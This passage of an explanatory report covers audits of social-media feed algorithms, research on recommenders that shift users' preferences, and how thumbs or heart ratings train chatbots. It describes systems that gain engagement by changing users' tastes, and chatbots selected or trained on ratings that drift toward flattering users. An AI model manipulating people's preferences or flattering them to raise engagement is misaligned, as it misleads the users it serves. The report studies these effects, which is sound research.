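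Tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than those in Twitter's, and more happiness. Out-group animosity fell too, but nearly all of the fall came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A Democrat would typically lose a tweet insulting Democrats and keep one insulting Republicans. The drop in partisanship likewise came mostly from removing the other side's tweets. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new one produced no statistically detectable improvement in how readers felt about the two political sides.

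Ranking by what people said they wanted therefore removed much of the hostility they disliked but kept the hostility they didn't mind. This conflicts with Agan and colleagues' finding that ranking by users' own ratings on Facebook would have weakened the preference for friends of the same race. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, and not just as a reflex that slower thought corrects.

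Because the rule allows only three possible scores, many tweets tie. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The feed scored just as well on stated preferences, because the variant only chose between tweets the user had rated equally.

These results are based on a pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. The pool may have included few civil tweets from political opponents. A platform choosing from thousands of candidates might find some that readers would welcome, but the audit could not test that.

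### Values and replies on X in 2024

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which led to the August 2026 headlines about ragebait, compared the feed with people's values instead of their ratings of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a standard psychological survey covering 19 values, including humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, and the researchers scored the posts for the same values.

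Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the values users had reported, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that went against those values. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein traces this mismatch to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from more common reactions such as likes. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) gives too broad an explanation, that people engage more with content they disagree with.

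X's published weights show how a rare reaction can have that much influence. In August 2026, an ordinary reply had a weight of 5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. If 6.8% of reactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would contribute 0.34 of a total of 0.806, or 42% of the score. The weights may have been different in 2024, and X has since changed how it treats replies, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the size of the effect in the study.

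The mismatch affected supporters of both parties, but it affected Democrats more. One possible reason is that Democrats reply more to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. Another, which Epstein also raises, is that X has more right-wing content. In an article carried by the South African site Stuff, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. Amplifying such posts for everyone would clash with many Democrats' values even if the algorithm had learned nothing from their angry replies. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

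People also sometimes want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who values tolerance may want to know when a politician says something intolerant. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted each tweet, so their audit is the better evidence of what people want to see.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

Outsiders who audit a company's feed cannot change its algorithm, but Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone write a feed for its users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three such feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

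The engagement feed took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to what the participant had liked before. The chronological feed showed recent posts, which were sampled from the whole platform rather than only from followed accounts, according to the paper's supplement. Their content closely matched what people on Bluesky were posting. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", used the same popular posts as the engagement feed but reordered the political ones.

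The engagement feed contained much more moral outrage and politics than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an increase of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase for political posts alone after the election, so the figure near 80% probably refers to outrage. These increases are relative, so if one in four posts in the chronological feed were political, a 57% increase would mean about two in five in the engagement feed.

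The gap may have widened after the election partly because Bluesky was changing. Its daily activity grew more than tenfold over the autumn, and in a sample of frequent posters, people who had joined since September wrote somewhat more outraged posts than people who had joined earlier. All three groups used Bluesky during the same weeks, so the newcomers' arrival cannot explain why the feeds differed, but it added to the outraged posts that the engagement feed could show.

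#### What participants believed about other users

Participants rated how appropriate others would find it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. Those with the engagement feed gave ratings about 5 points lower than those with the chronological feed, and they underestimated how tolerant other users were. The researchers had expected that seeing more toxic posts would make people think others found such posts acceptable. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady saying the opposite of what the study found, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight both report lower ratings. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts draw angry objections, and people who see a lot of fighting conclude that their network disapproves.

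Both groups misjudged others' tolerance only slightly. After adjusting for how often people logged in, the chronological group overestimated it by about 2 points before the election, and the engagement group underestimated it by about 3. All groups misjudged how common toxic posts were by much more. About 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, and the chronological group's guesses were about 33 percentage points too high. Before the election, the engagement group's guesses were nearly 4 points lower and so slightly more accurate, even though their feeds contained more toxic posts. But the engagement group saw their own political side as more hostile towards the other side, particularly after the election.

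#### The alternative feed

Published descriptions of the third feed conflict. Kellogg Insight reports that it did not moderate content and only turned down the loudest accounts. The supplement gives a scoring formula for political posts that does look at content:

score = α · P(toxic) + β · P(constructive) + γ · (superposter)

Here P(toxic) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a post is rude enough to drive people away, and P(constructive) is its estimate of the probability that a post makes a reasoned point without provocation. A superposter is someone who posts more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the top 1% of users. The researchers set the weights to rank constructive posts higher and to rank toxic posts and superposters' posts lower.

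The alternative feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. According to the paper's peer-review file, one referee had objected at the planning stage that such a result comes close to a manipulation check, a test of whether the treatment took place at all. The objection is fair for the alternative feed, since its designers built it to avoid toxic posts. It has less force for the engagement feed, which nobody had designed to select outrage.

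The feed with explicit aims showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded them. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed outrage, often as an indignant sentence at the end of a reasoned argument, and the engagement feed favoured those. Superposters wrote more toxic posts than other people but also more constructive ones, so holding them back reduced both.

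After the election, people with the alternative feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The groups did not differ in how often they logged in, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week. The login result is therefore weak evidence that a company could adopt such a feed without losing users.

### Whose behaviour the ranking counts

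Participants in the Bluesky experiment hardly engaged with the extreme posts. Those with the engagement feed saw more outrage and toxicity but did not like, share or reply to more of it. Among the posts they reacted to, the share that was toxic was about 1.6 percentage points lower than in the chronological group. A feed that learned only from these participants would have had little basis for showing them toxic posts.

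The ranking algorithm was learning mostly from people other than the participant. Brady and colleagues distinguished posts by accounts the participant followed from posts outside the participant's network that reached the feed because they were popular across the platform. At the peak, 15.8% of the posts from outside the network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from inside it, and the gap persisted throughout the study. Kellogg Insight describes the pattern as one in which small groups on the fringes of the network dominate both writing extreme posts and engaging with them.

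Popularity can easily have this effect, because a post needs engagement from only a tiny share of users to become a hit. On an imaginary network of 10 million people, a post with 10,000 likes would do very well, but only one user in a thousand would have liked it, and a random sample of 2,000 users would include about two of them. Low engagement with any single post is therefore to be expected. But if a great many users each occasionally liked a few outraged posts, the participants should have done so too, and they hardly did. This supports the idea that a small, active minority made the posts popular, though the experiment did not identify who had liked and shared them.

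Engagement-based ranking can show people posts because others reacted to them. This weakens the defence of engagement signals as revealed preferences, because those reactions don't reveal the preferences of the people who are shown the posts. A reader who scrolls past a furious argument has not shown that she likes it, but the next one may still appear at the top of her feed because strangers joined in.

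How far this carries over to bigger platforms depends on how they rank posts. The Bluesky feed relied heavily on popularity, whereas X's model predicts each user's reactions from that user's own history. It has less history for quiet users, so its predictions for them have to depend more on what other people did. The imbalance that Epstein and colleagues found on X was also partly among each user's actions rather than between users, since the few arguments a user joins can count for far more than their share of that user's reactions.

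### Why YouTube looks different

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these studies. They programmed bots to replay the viewing histories of real people. After replaying a person's history, one bot continued with the videos that person had gone on to watch, while others followed fixed rules for choosing among YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person had. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos.

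The researchers also had bots with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations lost their partisan lean after about 30 videos, while homepage recommendations changed more gradually. Milli and colleagues cite other research consistent with this, which found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of baseline. The YouTube study compared recommendations with what a person chose to watch, not with a chronological list of videos from subscribed channels. A committed partisan's choices are very partisan, so recommendations could be milder than those choices and still angrier than a chronological list, as with the woman at the start of this section, who looks up more angry content than her feed shows her.

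| Study | Platform and date | Comparison | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Newest tweets from followed accounts | Whom the user follows |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, September and October 2024 | The user's Following feed | Whom the user follows |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky, around the November 2024 election | Recent posts from across the platform | What people on the platform post |
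| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube, after changes in 2019 | Videos the same person went on to watch | The user's viewing history |

The usual comparison is barely possible on TikTok, because its main feed comes almost entirely from recommendations and following an account matters little. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts whose behaviour they controlled. Such experiments can reveal a skew in what the system recommends, but they can't show whether users want the videos, because dummy accounts have no preferences.

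Ranking also promotes different content on different platforms, even when compared with the same baseline. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in late 2020. These users then saw more political content, so the ranking on both platforms had been reducing it. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content, so the ranking there had been increasing uncivil content while reducing political content. The increase in uncivil content agrees better with the results from Twitter and Bluesky.

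Companies keep changing these systems, so the date of each audit matters. The YouTube bots tested recommendations from after 2019. By then, the company had altered its algorithm to limit extreme content and had been using viewer surveys alongside watch time for years. The Twitter audit was done before the platform was renamed X and switched to a model without hand-made features. No comparable audit of X has yet covered the weights it published in August 2026 or its later changes to them.

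## How feeds change the people they learn from

An audit compares what two feeds show a person at one moment. Over months the person may change too, partly because of what the feed has shown, and the system then learns from the changed person. The process is a loop:

1. The ranker predicts how a user will react to each candidate post and shows the posts with the highest scores.
2. The user reacts to some of these posts and may follow accounts she had never come across before.
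3. The platform logs her reactions and trains the model on them. The accounts she now follows also supply new candidate posts.
4. The updated ranker chooses again, with different predictions and a different pool.

Suppose a man joins X for news of his football club. The ranker adds some popular posts by a political activist, and he replies to two of them and follows the account. A month later his record shows an interest in politics, and the ranker correctly predicts that he will react to more political posts. He may have had this interest all along or acquired it from the feed, and the log looks the same either way. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that when a system keeps learning, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, they have changed, or it has taught them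 to behave in ways that raise its score.

People also learn what they like by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who works out her own tastes from what she has consumed so far. She succeeds if her experiences vary enough, but may fail if the same features always appear together. Someone whose feed shows politics only as furious argument can't easily tell whether the politics or the fury holds her attention, and a ranker that learns from the same posts can't separate the two either.

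The loop builds on itself only if ranking changes what people see, what they see changes what they think or want, and those changes alter the records the system learns from. The audits of Twitter, X and Bluesky leave little doubt that ranking changes what people see. Experiments on attitudes have had mixed results, and hardly any studies have tested whether changed attitudes alter what a system learns.

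### Why a system might gain from changing its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The audience changes if users develop new interests or if the least predictable users leave. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

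A system that maximises engagement has an incentive to change people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that some tastes produce more engagement than others, for instance because more content exists for them or because people hold them more strongly. Suppose a woman watches 20 minutes of gardening videos a day. If the platform switched her to conspiracy videos, she would watch only 15 minutes a day for the first month, but 30 a day after that, once she had acquired the taste. A system that maximised today's watch time would keep showing her gardening videos. A system that maximised watch time over a year would switch her, because it would lose 150 minutes in the first month and gain 3,350 over the remaining 335 days.

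The incentive therefore depends on how long a period the score covers. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so it doesn't reward a ranking that lowers engagement today but raises it next month. But Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards using reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta.

Short-sighted systems can also acquire the incentive by accident, as Krueger and colleagues showed with a simple test. A program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other became less variable at the next step and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the program guessed zero for both. The researchers then added a procedure that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies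 of the best. This often produced programs that guessed above 0.5, because the procedure favoured copies whose earlier guesses had made the later ones easier.

Platforms do something comparable when they run A/B tests for weeks and keep the version that brings the most people back. In principle, such a test could favour a version that changed its users, even if the model inside it predicted only the next click. This is an analogy, and Krueger and colleagues tested the effect only in a simulated news recommender. The copying procedure made users' interests drift earlier and faster there, though they had built some drift into the simulation.

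Carroll and colleagues simulated the effect of having a recommender look further ahead. Their artificial users tended to adopt tastes that the feed made convenient, and they behaved more predictably with some tastes than with others. The table gives total engagement over ten steps and how much the users would have valued the same choices if their tastes had not changed, or had changed only as they would with a random feed.

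| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that would make them engage more. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less, so a system can change people without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that this is not true of every real setting.

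#### What would count as evidence

People's tastes drift anyway, so a change in a platform's users would not show that its feed caused the change. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing them with people who get a random feed. A difference would show that the ranking changes people, but not that the system does so because the change raises engagement. That conclusion would need further evidence, such as users drifting towards the tastes that produce the most engagement, and drifting further when the system optimises over a longer period. The strongest evidence would be recommendations that lowered engagement at first and recovered the loss later from the same users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice, and none of the field experiments below was designed to detect an incentive to change users.

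Evidence that a feed changed a user's preferences would not show that the change was bad for the user. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recipe app gave him the taste, the change would register as a deviation when compared with the preferences he would have developed under a random feed, although he would welcome it. They therefore want systems to learn which changes people would accept, and perhaps to ask them first. They concede that a system could get around this by changing what people wish they liked.

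### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

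The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
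| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four figures for switching on are statistically significant. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side, did not change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

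About 3,760 participants had started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm off more precisely than the effects of switching it on. A small sample therefore can't explain why switching it off had so little effect.

#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts in their chronological feed.

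The researchers could check part of this explanation because some participants ran a browser extension that recorded both feeds, even the one they were not using. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in those of people who had never switched. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment, so this is direct evidence that past ranking affects the chronological baseline.

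The experiment does not prove that the new follows caused the new opinions, since both resulted from the same switch. The two groups of users may also have differed from the start, because people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may respond differently to the same posts. Matching the groups on age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality differences could contribute to it.

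The shift may have been a by-product of engagement, Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the algorithm promoted whatever held attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects may also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. The experiment measured what the algorithm did, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that X intended to move people to the right. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

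### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before this experiment, the main evidence suggested that changing people's feeds did not change their attitudes. In 2020, Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users saw different posts and spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge had not changed significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight preregistered attitude measures changed detectably.

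Both Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who already used the algorithm. Their results fit the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, where attitudes did not change either. Nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never used it, so the 2020 results cannot show that years of ranking had no effect.

#### The dispute over emergency measures

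In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that Facebook's algorithm was not in its normal state during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed, some intended to make untrustworthy news less visible. The algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison therefore changed partway through the experiment, and they did not report the changes.

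Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the 24% drop applied to the whole experiment and both teams had measured the same thing, the normal algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the difference Guess and colleagues found. Neither condition holds exactly, because the measures were in place for only part of the experiment and the teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

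The original researchers stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

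The objection is strong against any claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, but weaker against the finding on attitudes. The emergency measures probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and this wider gap still did not change attitudes. But the measures may also have made the algorithmic feed that the experiment compared with the chronological one less inflammatory than usual.

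#### What experiments on individuals leave out

The 2020 experiment has another limitation, which would remain even if Meta had changed nothing. Milli and colleagues point out that it could not capture effects that arise because ranking changes what people post. The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) focuses on these effects. As people learn what spreads, the posts available to everyone gradually change. If politicians write angrier posts because anger spreads, users with a chronological feed see those posts too, so an experiment that compares two groups of readers misses the effect. Clementson argues that this effect exists but does not measure its size.

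### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content instead of the whole feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their For You feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension could move any post that expressed at least four of them.

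The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added such posts from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23%. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5.

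Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American affective polarization. The comparison reflects how slowly the national average moves as much as how strong the treatment was. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible values extending almost to zero. The final survey came the day after the study ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but the final survey showed no lasting effect on emotions.

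Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization on the same platform, but the two results are compatible. They compared X's own feeds, which differ in many ways, including the amount of entertainment and news, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed almost nothing except hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues showed that ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, but they did not show that X's algorithm makes people feel worse about it than a chronological feed would.

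They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a ranker that counted all reactions equally would tend to show more political posts without favouring hostile ones. X's high weight on replies could still favour posts that start arguments.

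Together, the experiments make it likely that feeds can slightly change some political attitudes within weeks. It is unknown how large the effects become after years of use or how far they extend to other platforms.

### Whether the changes alter what the system learns

Part of this feedback loop doesn't require any change in the user's attitudes. When a user follows an activist the algorithm recommended, the activist's later posts become candidates for her feed, even if she followed him only out of curiosity. The follows that Gauthier and colleagues measured are evidence of this. But they did not have access to X's model, so they could not test whether its predictions about these users also changed.

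*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides more direct evidence about learning, from a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender treated the change as information about their tastes. After the campaign ended, the recommender kept showing these users different categories of content, and their engagement stayed higher. The paper argues that the shift in categories, along with differences between users, points to adaptation by the recommender and not just to persuasion or the campaign's novelty.

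This shows that a system can learn from behaviour that the platform itself produced, but it does not show that users' attitudes changed. The researchers suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to uncover tastes that people already had, in which case the recommender had found something its users liked but had never been offered. A less favourable explanation is that the campaign started a habit and the recommender kept it going. More engagement is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure what people wanted before the campaign and again after a period in which the recommender had stopped showing them the new content.

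## How user ratings enter chatbot training, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A feed can respond to what a user did a minute ago. Chatbot developers usually work more slowly, collecting ratings from many users, training a new version of the model and releasing it to everyone. Ratings can serve as a reward signal during training. After training, developers can also compare candidate versions on live traffic and release the one that users rate higher or use more.

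### Training and selection

A single thumbs-up has almost no effect on training, but the reward model learns whatever features the liked answers share, and the chatbot then produces more answers with those features.

Selection can have a similar result without any training on ratings. Suppose a company trains five versions of a chatbot on different mixes of example answers written by its staff, so the versions differ slightly in tone. The company tries each on a small group of users for a week and releases the one with the most thumbs-up, which happens to praise people a little more than the others. It then makes five variants of the winner and repeats the test. After ten rounds the chatbot may flatter users a good deal, although it was never trained on ratings and nobody at the company wanted flattery. The copying procedure that Krueger and colleagues tested worked in much the same way,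 keeping the best-scoring programs and dropping the worst.

Meta documented this kind of selection in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared each new version with the current one for a week, typically giving each 10% of traffic. It measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

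Meta also used these tests to choose its training methods. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after the new one increased breadth by 1.5% in a test. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The developers changed many things between versions, so selection by engagement may explain only part of that rise.

### Why thumbs ratings are hard to learn from

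Users usually rate less than a few percent of their interactions with a chatbot, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). Those who do leave ratings tend to be delighted or, far more often, annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite an earlier publication of their own in which a deployed system's ratings suggested a satisfaction rate of 34%, when the actual rate was 83%.

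A gap that large can arise because dissatisfied users leave ratings more often than satisfied ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 83,000 are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developers receive 830 thumbs-up and 1,615 thumbs-down, so only 34% of the ratings are positive.

Developers can partly correct for this if they know roughly how often users give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on a public dataset with simulated ratings. With those rough figures, their estimates were off from the true quality by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. Without the figures, their statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, and a corrected average still does not show which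 answers were liked by users who left no rating.

The mix of people who send feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs or taking over their personal decisions became more common in the data. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started sending feedback.

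Another difficulty is that users give a thumbs-up to a single answer without comparing it to another. The rating shows only that the answer met one user's expectations, not whether it was better than an alternative, as a choice between two answers would. Those expectations may be high for a lawyer checking a contract and low for someone who wanted a joke.

Nie and colleagues found several ways in which this misled models trained to predict thumbs ratings on Meta's characters:

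- Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer it led to. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict ratings well by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
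- The models relied too much on signs earlier in the conversation that the user was already pleased.

Asking users to choose between two answers can avoid some of these problems. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted on a personal blog, reports that ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o. But each comparison interrupts the user, whereas a thumbs button can appear under every answer.

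### Learning from single ratings with KTO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on choices between answers without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can't use a thumbs-up on a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for such ratings because KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

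Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and care less about each further gain. KTO applies this to the probability that a model will write a given answer. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and does the following for each rated answer:

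1. It calculates r, the logarithm of how many times likelier the model now is to write this answer than the frozen copy was.
2. It subtracts the reference point z, which is the average of r over the answers the model would now write to the prompt.
3. It converts the difference into a value with an S-shaped curve. The value of a good answer rises as the answer becomes likelier, and the value of a bad answer rises as it becomes less likely.

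In symbols,

value of a good answer = λ_D · σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_U · σ(β(z − r))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training adjusts the model to increase the average value over all the rated answers. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens out, and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count.

When β and the λs are 1, a good answer whose probability has risen as much as the average has a value of 0.5. The value is 0.67 if the probability has risen twice as much, 0.80 if four times as much, and 0.89 if eight times as much. Each doubling adds less than the one before, so training soon has more effect on other answers. The usual β is 0.1, which makes the curve much more gradual.

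The reference point, z, prevents training from increasing the score by making every answer more likely by the same factor, because z would rise too and the good answers would score no higher. The model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers, and if the main difference is that they flatter the user, it learns to flatter.

KTO is based on prospect theory, but its default settings give good and bad answers equal weight, so they include no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly use the weights to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. When there is one good answer for every ten bad ones, they recommend counting each good answer 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one. When avoiding bad answers matters more, as in preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad answers more weight. As in X's ranker, the weights both correct for rarity and reflect a judgement about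 importance.

In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40% after DPO. Another model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes KTO as well suited to limited or imbalanced feedback. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made their good and bad labels by splitting up existing datasets of paired choices, and did not test KTO on thumbs ratings from a live product. Although KTO does not need a second answer for comparison, it cannot correct for which users chose to press the button or why.

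Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO's default update favours the one most of them prefer, whereas DPO can favour the minority's choice under some conditions. KTO also learns little from labels that strongly conflict with what the model already does, many of which may be mistakes. Both properties limit the damage from a few odd ratings, but neither helps if most raters like being agreed with.

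### Meta's training on heart reactions

The clearest public test of training on live reactions also comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people give to about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI assistant. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in the second week. The link was weaker for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

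The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart, adding examples with hearts so that these messages made up 10% of the data. They combined it with two other reward models trained on experts' judgements, one for helpfulness (with a fixed weight of 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). Three versions of the assistant differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

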